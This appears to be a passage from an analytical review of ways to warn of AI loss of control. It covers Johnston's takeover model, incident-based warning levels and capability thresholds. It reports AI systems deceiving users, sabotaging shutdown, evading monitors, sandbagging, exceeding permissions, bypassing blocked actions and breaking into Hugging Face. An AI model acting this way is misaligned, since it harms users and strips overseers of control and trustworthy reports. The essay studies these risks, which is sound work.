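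Johnston chose the leakage rate to keep today's uncooperative share steady, not from direct evidence, so errors in the other inputs also affect it. EleutherAI's summary of the calibration gives a range of 0.062 to 0.083, but the published formula gives about 0.052 to 0.061 at the central values (arithmetic). The discrepancy matters because the uncooperative share would settle at about 19% with leakage of 0.052 but rise until takeover with leakage of 0.083 (arithmetic).

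### What would change the central result

On the central path, the uncooperative share rises slowly, from 5% today to about 6% at parity (arithmetic). It crosses 10% when AI does about ten times as much work as people. Johnston tried changing only the human inputs: the starting share, the rate at which people leak uncooperative AI, and their skill at monitoring. None of these changes kept the share below 10%, because human work eventually becomes negligible and the path converges on the same level.

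Some other changes do make a difference:

| Change to one input | What it would mean | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|
| Halve leakage from cooperative AI | Well-behaved AI makes half as many slips as estimated | Just under 10% |
| Lower self-propagation below 0.7 | Uncooperative work reproduces at least 30% less effectively than cooperative work | Under 10% |
| Triple monitoring | Companies spend three times as much on it relative to AI development, or it proves that much easier | Just under 10% |
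| Multiply the fix rate by six | Known misbehaviour halves in about three weeks instead of four months | About 10% |
| Raise self-propagation by 3–4% | Uncooperative work reproduces slightly better than cooperative work | 100% (takeover) |

Johnston sees leakage and self-propagation mainly as facts about the world that people will discover, whereas companies could choose to spend more on monitoring and fixing. He concludes that the industry underinvests in safety, perhaps by a factor of three.

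Faster fixing soon stops helping, because developers can fix only the misbehaviour they have observed. Multiplying the fix rate by six raises the proportion of caught problems that get fixed from 56% to 88% (arithmetic), but even an extremely high fix rate would leave the uncooperative share at about 8%. Monitoring has more room to improve, but it has to keep up with both deliberate evasion and the growing complexity of AI systems. If uncooperative AI stopped deliberately evading monitors, the uncooperative share would still settle between 17% and 18% (arithmetic).

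The central path is sensitive to self-propagation because only a weak tendency returns the uncooperative share to 25%. If the uncooperative pool grew to 50% of AI work, it would take about 49% of new production, so its share would fall only slowly. At every share between 25% and 100%, the pool's share of work and its share of new production differ by less than one percentage point (arithmetic). A reproductive advantage of 3–4% is enough to cancel this difference, and the pool then keeps growing until it has taken over.

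Nobody knows self-propagation to within 4%, so the calibration can't show whether the outcome would be a 25% share or a takeover. The more useful result is that staying in the safe region would take a fairly large change.

### The simulated futures

Johnston also ran the model hundreds of times, each time drawing seven uncertain inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. He discarded combinations in which observability was changing implausibly fast. In 35% of the runs, the uncooperative share settled below 10%, which he counts as a good outcome.

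This 35% depends heavily on the ranges Johnston chose and is not an observed frequency. Different but equally reasonable ranges could give a very different figure. He drew self-propagation evenly from between 0.85 and 1.35, so the average draw was about 1.1, above the central value of 1. That works out to about 62% of draws above 1.04, which is roughly the tipping point on the central path. The range for leakage, by contrast, includes many optimistic values. About 37% of the draws are below half the central estimate, although another 18% are above 0.22, to represent worlds where alignment is very hard. These percentages are from before he discarded any combinations.

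The simulations are more informative about how far a simple reading should change people's minds. Suppose auditors check, at parity, whether observed misbehaviour is above today's level of 2.5%. The chance of a good outcome, 35% before the check, rises to 60% if misbehaviour is at or below that level and falls to 29% if it is above. When AI does five times as much work as people, the corresponding chances after the check are 79% and 22%.

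These percentages imply roughly the following outcomes for every 100 simulated worlds (arithmetic):

| Time of reading | Observed misbehaviour | End well | End badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | At or below today's level | 12 | 8 |
| Parity | Above today's level | 23 | 57 |
| Five times parity | At or below today's level | 18 | 5 |
| Five times parity | Above today's level | 17 | 60 |

An alarm that sounded whenever the reading at parity was above today's level would miss 8 of the 65 bad worlds and give a false alarm in 23 of the 35 good ones. Waiting until five times parity would reduce the misses to 5 and the false alarms to 17, but would leave less time to act.

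Real auditors would probably do worse than Johnston's simulated ones, who measure the observed rate perfectly and know exactly what it was at the start. On the central path, observed misbehaviour rises from 2.5% today to only about 2.9% at parity and about 4% at five times parity (arithmetic). Johnston's estimate of today's rate ranges from 1% to 5%, so a rise of 0.4 percentage points would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

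The reading is informative even though uncooperative AI works to hide misbehaviour, because the observed rate usually rises along with the true one, but by less. Johnston gives two reasons for this. Evasion already builds up as AI systems become more complex, so a little extra uncooperative work adds only slightly to it. Uncooperative AI also has to operate for a while before it can develop new ways to hide, and monitors can catch some of what it does during that time.

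### Why a clean record never certifies safety

The rate of misbehaviour that auditors observe is the true rate multiplied by observability, the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch. An observed rate of 2.5% could mean that monitors catch half of a true rate of 5% or a fifth of a true rate of 12.5%. Auditors can't tell which from the observed rate alone, even though only one of these true rates is inside Johnston's safe region.

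For every good path that Johnston sampled from the simulations, he found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. Two points is a wide margin when today's level is 2.5%, so better measurement might help auditors tell some of these pairs apart. But if falling observability offset the growth in misbehaviour on a bad path, auditors could not distinguish it from a good one unless they could also measure observability.

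A high reading is easier to interpret, because if monitors correctly flag 20% of AI work as misbehaviour, the true rate must be at least 20%. By parity, about a third of the sampled paths differ from every good path by more than one percentage point. Observed misbehaviour can therefore be good evidence of danger, but a low rate is at best mildly reassuring. EleutherAI's illustrated introduction calls falling misbehaviour good news but "far from a guarantee of safety".

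### How far to trust the result

The most serious objection is that the model assumes all misbehaviour propagates itself, which Johnston agrees is crude. If only a tenth of misbehaviour did, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. Google DeepMind's audits suggest that the true fraction may be too small to measure easily, in which case the uncooperative share would be much smaller still.

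He may well be right that self-propagation will become more common, but he has no data on how much or how quickly. The 25% figure is best read as a useful estimate of what would happen if misbehaviour became self-propagating while remaining as common as it is now, not as a forecast that misbehaviour will become self-propagating. A warning system that tracked misbehaviour in general could raise many false alarms about behaviour that never spreads.

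Johnston defends the model's constant rates as a reasonable default because trends in AI have often been smooth. The assumption probably makes the results too optimistic in at least one respect, since the proportion of good outcomes fell from 35% to between 20% and 29% when he let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate.

The work is also a blog post that no journal has peer-reviewed, and EleutherAI describes it as less rigorous than academic research usually is. AI systems handled the derivations and the code, gathered most of the evidence and drafted many sections. Two of them also read Anthropic's audit scores off bar charts. Johnston designed the structure, made the final judgements about the inputs and rewrote most of the drafts.

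However, the mathematics holds up fairly well. Solving the published equations by hand reproduces all four of the changes that bring the share down to about 10%, and a tipping point at a self-propagation rate of about 1.04 (arithmetic). Apart from the leakage range, the problem seems to be the inputs rather than the calculations, so better measurements would help, while more peer review of the equations would do little.

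The model has passed one weak empirical test. It implies that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in an older AI model that has not changed, and Johnston found this pattern in Anthropic's model cards. But almost anyone would expect a better audit to find more, even without his equations. Misbehaviour scores would also rise if the newer audits flagged more innocent behaviour.

### The predicted upward bend

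Johnston's most distinctive prediction is that the trend in observed misbehaviour will start to bend upwards as AI does more of the work of building AI, if companies keep putting the same effort into finding and fixing misbehaviour. The cause would be self-propagation, which accounts for a larger share of new production as humans do a smaller share of the work.

AI companies' system cards since July 2026 mostly report improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. This evidence is unusually relevant because work inside an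 AI company is much closer than ordinary customer use to the situations the model covers.

OpenAI also based a test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none.

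These results count slightly against the bend but come much too early to refute it. On the central path, observed misbehaviour rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point over the first three months (arithmetic), which is too little for any system card to detect. Companies have also changed their effort, so the prediction's condition no longer holds. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began monitoring everything its Astra models do with tools inside the company, and began requiring models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them.

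The model also predicts that misbehaviour will fall on tests of known failures, because developers keep fixing what they have documented. The bend, if it comes, should appear in total misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody has yet written a test for. Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original tests for blackmail, but a broad search of new simulated settings still found concerning behaviour. A company could keep reporting better scores on its old tests while total misbehaviour stayed level or rose.

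Fewer flags could also mean that monitors are catching a smaller share of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught by internal monitors. If the true rate of misbehaviour had not changed, observability would have had to halve to produce half as many flags. OpenAI's findings come mostly from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, so they don't show how much of the drop in flags reflects better behaviour.

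Some outside readers are doubtful. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face incident, said he was not encouraged to see specific misbehaviours fall from high rates to about zero, the news site Transformer reported. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6 Astra*, his review of the system card, that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in one of the tests that tempt a model to misbehave, Sol nearly always reasoned about how it would be graded, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. OpenAI has since added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

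Johnston expects that a real bend would come with evidence of misbehaviour passing between models, tools or sessions. One possible channel is subliminal learning. EleutherAI's *Research Notes* gives some new evidence that the effect survives when the teacher and student models differ in size, architecture and training data. If so, a trait could spread more widely than if the models had to be near-copies. But the trait in these experiments was a preference, and the researchers trained one model directly on another's output. To confirm the prediction, someone would have to find misbehaviour spreading this way during ordinary AI development.

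## The case for watching behaviour: indicators and warning levels

Johnston's forecast depends on numbers that nobody has measured, such as the rate at which uncooperative AI reproduces itself. Watching behaviour requires fewer assumptions. Observers raise a warning level as cases accumulate, without estimating the chance of a takeover. People who reject Johnston's equations can still accept that an AI agent deleted a database and lied about it.

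Warning levels are also familiar to the people who would have to act on them. British security officials adjust protective measures to a terrorism threat level, and the US military uses the DEFCON scale of readiness.

### Indications and warning

US military intelligence analysts developed this method, called *indications and warning*, after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. An indicator is something an adversary might do to prepare for an attack, and analysts list the indicators before they see any. An indication is evidence that one of these things is happening. Intelligence collectors use the list to decide where to look, and one or more indications can trigger a response that officials have already planned.

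For example, analysts might list the movement of fuel to border bases as an indicator. A satellite photograph of tankers at one of those bases would then be an indication. The tankers might be there only for an exercise, but that is less likely if the army has also cancelled leave and set up field hospitals.

Writing the list of indicators first makes it harder to explain away an awkward event. It also stops analysts from treating every alarming headline as a sign of what they fear.

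### The seven indicators

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology. They drew mainly on four closed-door discussions between April and October 2025 with people from AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy. They also interviewed AI researchers and engineers, and ran two exercises in which participants acted out an AI crisis. The result is a list of seven behaviours:

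| Indicator | What to watch for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing to be aligned |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, by lying or by leaving out key facts |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what people have allowed |
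| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but is not the intended one |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned after deployment |

The list rests on expert judgement, because there are no past takeovers to check it against.

The evidence behind the indicators varies a lot, as one documented case for each of three of them shows:

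- **Deception.** The coding agent that wiped a production database in 2025 also created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion. It then falsely claimed that the data could not be restored.
- **Self-preservation.** Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let their computing environment shut down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer but did not eliminate it in every model.
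- **Goal misgeneralisation.** Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right.

All three cases count equally as indications, even though the database case harmed a real user, the shutdown case was an experiment, and the game involved a small system that could not threaten anyone.

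The categories also overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues file the database case under deception, self-preservation and scheming, which matters because the higher warning levels depend partly on how many indicators appear together. They classify security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, although some of it may just be bad code. They write that all seven indicators have already appeared, but they assign none of their 11 groups of cases to unauthorised resource acquisition, even though at least one would qualify because it involves an experiment in which models copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

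### The warning levels

The scale runs from 0 to 5. "Production" here means ordinary use, as opposed to research and testing.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, Medium | Several research findings point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in production; behaviour in deployment remains sporadic |
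| 3, High | Several production incidents show a consistent pattern; two or more indicators occur together in the same system or context; or indicators become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, Severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
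| 5, Emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale; or an AI system pursues misaligned objectives on its own, with cascading effects across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the scale in February 2026, they took no formal position on which level the world had reached. Their evidence rules out Levels 0 and 1, because the database incident happened in production. By their reading, the incident combined three indicators with concealment and real harm, which meets every condition in the first Level 4 criterion except widespread incidents. The schema separates these conditions with semicolons, so it is unclear whether all of them must hold. If any one is enough, the database deletion alone put the world at Level 4 in 2025.

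Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the framework, gave a simpler test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). She said that people can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but may be starting to lose that ability at Level 4. This test gives a sensible result for the database, since its owner could recover from the loss. But the listed criteria for Level 4 do not mention reversibility, so two careful analysts could rate the same event two levels apart.

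### Where does the Hugging Face attack belong?

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a good trial of the scale because it fits several levels at once:

| Level | Reasons to place the attack here | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It began in a controlled evaluation | It reached real production servers |
| 2 | It was one of a few incidents | It also meets criteria for Level 3 |
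| 3 | It combined at least two indicators, and earlier models had given up at the same obstacle | The agents were working on a test, not an ordinary task |
| 4 | The agents broke through their containment and acted outside their limits for more than four days | Hugging Face detected and contained them |

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology on 6 August 2026, assigns Level 2. It gives the same level to two other sets of incidents, the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations during evaluations and the misbehaviour of agents during cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its reasons are that the behaviour had moved from tests into production and that the incidents converged on one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

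Level 3 fits the written criteria better. The same analysts found both unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face attack, and two indicators in one system meet a criterion for Level 3. They also noted that the agents seemed focused on finishing a task, with no broader aim, that some safety filters were off, and that nobody was monitoring in real time. These are fair reasons to be less worried, but none of the schema's criteria cover them.

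The British case is even harder to fit into Level 2. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The Institute for Security and Technology counted three indicators, which meets one of the conditions for Level 4, although the maintainer refused the code and the testers found no resulting harm.

Part of the trouble is that the scale rates both the state of the world and individual events. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues modelled it partly on the UK's terrorism threat levels, which describe the general state of a threat, and partly on a US scale for the severity of individual cyber incidents. Its criteria therefore include "widespread production incidents", which can only describe the world, and "three or more indicators in a single case", which can only describe an event. The schema has no rule for how far one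 bad event should raise the world's level, or for when to lower it again. Rating events and the world separately would avoid much of this confusion.

### Collecting incidents from the real world

A different design starts with what users report. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for evidence of scheming. They also counted related behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned. Their work for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had four steps:

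1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with words for scheming or alarm, and that contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence for scheming out of 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
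4. The researchers merged reports of the same event and were left with 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

Two experts rated 52 of the posts to check Claude's scoring. Claude's scores agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This suggests the scoring is consistent, though 52 posts is a small sample.

Most of the incidents were weak evidence. About 74% scored 5, which can mean that the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Most of the harm across the collection was limited or easy to undo.

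Still, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. This would have met the Level 3 criteria, on at least one reading, months before the Hugging Face attack. For instance, coding assistants repeatedly released code after users had forbidden it, which looks like a consistent pattern across deployments.

Incident counts can rise because people pay more attention. To test this, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the increase with the number of posts that passed the first filter, which grew only 1.7-fold. After this adjustment, incidents still nearly tripled. But the adjustment accounts for how much people talk about scheming and not for how much they use AI agents. If people gave agents three times as much work over the period, the rate of misbehaviour per task may not have changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use of agents, or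 better reporting of good evidence, could explain some of the increase.

More recent figures show how unstable the counts are. The Centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) presents this as a sharp deterioration, but July's incidents work out at 9.9 a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found between 9 February and 12 March. If the Observatory still counts in the same way, reports fell by about half in the spring and then recovered. The Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins also became public in July, so people were more likely to notice and post about their own cases.

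The counts also miss many incidents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. An incident enters the record only if someone notices it, recognises it as significant and posts about it on X. A secretary whose AI assistant quietly misfiles a contract probably won't do all three. Successful deception never appears in the count, so a falling count is no more reassuring than a low observed rate in Johnston's model.

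Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines. That seems the right way to use the data. A cluster of reports about one drug can justify an investigation even if nobody knows how many people took it. Likewise, a sudden cluster of similar reports about one AI model is worth following up, although the monthly total is weak evidence of whether AI is becoming less safe. Calculating a rate would require knowing how much work agents do, and AI companies know that much better than outsiders.

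A smaller collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, gives more weight to severity. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, the AI evaluation organisation that compiled it, scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and found elements of both in 25. A warning system could use a list like this to see whether the worst cases are getting worse, which a count dominated by minor incidents would obscure.

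### The AI Safety Clock

The simplest design reduces everything to one number. The business school IMD introduced its AI Safety Clock in 2024, with midnight standing for the arrival of artificial general intelligence that nobody controls. According to IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), its researchers set the time by considering how capable AI systems are, how quickly they are improving, how independently they act, and how closely they are connected to physical infrastructure such as power grids. They also consider regulation, so the EU's AI Act moved the clock back and the veto of a California safety bill moved it forward. In November 2024 the clock stood at 29 minutes to midnight.

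The clock's single number is easy to remember and report but hard to interpret. The minutes do not correspond to any period of time or probability, and IMD's explanation gives no formula for combining the factors. A new law and a more capable model could cancel out, leaving the clock unchanged despite two important developments. None of the factors IMD describes is a record of AI systems lying or resisting shutdown, so the clock wouldn't necessarily move if such incidents became common. The clock may help draw public attention to the risk, but an official deciding what to do could learn more from the separate factors.

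### The AI Risk Barometer

The Institute for Security and Technology has a second project, the *AI Risk Barometer*, which it launched in October 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Despite its name, the barometer is a survey of what national security professionals think, not a measurement of what AI systems do.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most survey respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Another main finding was that the US government cannot verify what the leading AI companies claim. Tkeshelashvili (2026) reported the results in September in *AI and the Future of National Security*. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the survey had 111 respondents and ran from late April to mid-July, so most of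 them probably answered before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

Repeating the survey would show whether officials' views change after an incident, which would help test whether anyone listens to warnings. But it can't show whether those views are correct, because experts who read the same alarming news could all become more worried at once without any new evidence about how AI systems behave.

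### Are the laboratory findings real?

Much of the evidence for the indicators comes from experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise the criticism that some of these experiments push a model towards unethical choices or lead it to play an evil AI. Such experiments may show that a model can scheme when the setup encourages it, but not that it tends to scheme.

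A few incidents from ordinary use are enough to show that a behaviour exists outside the laboratory, even if some of the screenshots documenting them are misleading. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found an AI system that was blocked from deleting files and looked for another way to delete them. In another report, Google's Gemini was supposed only to plan changes to some code, but it started a second agent that had permission to make them.

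Observations of models in real-world use cannot replace experiments. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no examples of models deliberately underperforming in tests or pretending to be aligned during training, because these behaviours make sense only in those settings. Both are among the behaviours that would most undermine a warning system, so researchers still have to look for them in experiments.

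The line between tests and real use is also less clear than the warning levels require. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its next step would be an actual attack if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test would stay at Level 1, but it could do real damage if it mistook a real system for a test.

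### What a level leaves out

A warning level describes only the present, so Johnston's case for forecasting applies to all of these designs. Military analysts partly avoid this problem because they know the order of events. An army has to move fuel and ammunition before it can invade, so analysts who see evidence of those movements can also make a rough forecast.

Nobody knows of an equivalent sequence for AI takeover. The levels run from the laboratory to isolated incidents, widespread incidents and finally the failure of control. This matches the working group's view that people could lose control gradually. But if an AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction, the level might stay at 1 or 2 until shortly before control failed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise much of this, warning that loss of control could come by an unforeseen route, that the systems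 may already be in use at scale by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. Verma has since argued, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

A warning level can still be useful without a forecast. A government could agree in advance to inspect a company's monitoring after any Level 3 incident, and it would not need to know the probability of takeover to see that the inspection was worthwhile. Halting AI development is different, because it would be so disruptive that officials would need some idea of what would happen if they did nothing.

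Records of behaviour could also improve the forecast. Johnston most needs evidence on whether misbehaviour spreads from one generation of AI to the next, but none of the seven indicators specifically tracks this. It falls only under broader categories, such as scheming to preserve a goal through an update, or deception aimed at the training data of future models. If it were a separate indicator, observers would know to look for it, and the cases they found would help replace one of the forecast's weakest guesses with evidence.

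## The case for capability thresholds

The argument for capability thresholds is that an AI system needs both the ability and the inclination to take over, so a system that lacks the ability is safe whatever its inclinations. If a developer can show that a model can't break into well-defended computers or improve itself without people, the developer doesn't need to know whether the model would try. The developer also doesn't need Johnston's self-propagation rate or a count of AI systems telling lies.

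In 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities as an early warning of extreme risks. They also proposed testing whether a model would tend to use those capabilities for harm. AI companies have built their safety frameworks mainly around the capability tests.

### How a threshold works

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a harm it wants to prevent and works out what a model would have to be able to do to cause it. The developer can promise stricter responses as capability grows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, for example, has two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level needs such safeguards even during development.

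Developers can add a safety margin by making the test easier than the real task. In 2025 METR had RE-Bench, a set of short, self-contained AI research problems. Charles Foster of METR called it "an early warning sign" in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, because real AI research is much harder. A model that fails the easier test almost certainly can't do the real work, but one that passes may still be some way from doing it.

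Developers can add another kind of margin by responding as soon as they can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, instead of waiting for proof that it has.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

The ability to automate AI research matters especially for takeover, because it could bring other dangerous abilities sooner than people expect them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes the danger as the misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", according to Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They propose two thresholds of their own, which came out of a workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Companies and researchers draw the line in quite different places:

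| Threshold | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, "dramatic acceleration" | AI progress at twice its earlier pace |
| OpenAI, Critical | Progress between model generations at five times the earlier pace, sustained for several months |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | A company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers |
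| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold Two | AI agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and a handful of people |

Threshold One is close to Johnston's parity, where AI contributes as much as people do. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they want safeguards in place before a company reaches either one.

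*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold would come too late, after about three years of progress. That figure depends on what OpenAI means by "several months". At five times the normal pace, seven months would bring about three years of progress, but three months would bring only 15 months of progress. The more serious problem seems to be that OpenAI has not defined the period or how to compare one generation's improvement with another's, so a company could be well past the threshold on one reasonable reading without admitting it.

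Thresholds for undermining oversight are less developed. Chin and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's policy focuses on this danger. But The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI put deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication and bypassing safety mechanisms into separate "Research Categories", which cover areas it considers too poorly understood, or too hard to test, to treat like hacking or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, does include risk tiers for loss of control.

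### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks has had the most serious trial so far. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

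On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power the monitored models use.

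OpenAI described further tests in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

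OpenAI then declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It released the model within days but limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The threshold worked well in one respect. OpenAI changed what it was doing 25 days before it was confident that Astra had crossed the line, which is how a safety margin should work. The evidence was also unusually concrete, because it is easier to settle whether an exploit works than whether a model's lie was really deception.

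It is less clear that the threshold was in the right place. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several safety experts told Fortune that the company's models appeared to have already reached Critical, its top level, though OpenAI had rated none of them above High at the time (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). The experts may have been reading too much into one attack, since the definition of Critical requires success against many hardened systems or a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish. Even so, models rated below Critical had broken into a real company.

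The promised response was also open to interpretation. Fortune describes OpenAI's policy as a pledge to pause development at the Critical level until it had better controls, but the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met this requirement. There is no published limit on how much risk is acceptable, so OpenAI relied on its own judgement of its product when it decided to release Astra.

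A threshold can also give its warning only once. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a more capable successor to a model at that level has no further cyber threshold to cross. OpenAI had launched such a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The company now relies on further checks instead. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that every model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

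### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One reasonable argument for this is that if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, less careful developers will build the leading models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He does want development to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it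 came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A pledge that a company wouldn't keep under pressure might also be worse than none, because governments could rely on it.

But the change makes the threshold much less useful as a warning. Fixing a response in advance is meant to make people choose it before they know how much money it will cost them. If the response depends on how close the competition is, outsiders can no longer tell from a test result what the company will do.

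Amodei responds by proposing a law that binds everyone. It would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. A binding law would deal with the competitive argument within one country, but not between countries.

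### METR's time horizon

Capability thresholds are useful only if the measurements behind them are reliable. The best-known general measure of what AI agents can do is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR records how long people take to do a large set of tasks, then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's success rate by task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

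The method needs tasks that are hard enough for the model to fail. In 2026 such tasks started to run out for the best models, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

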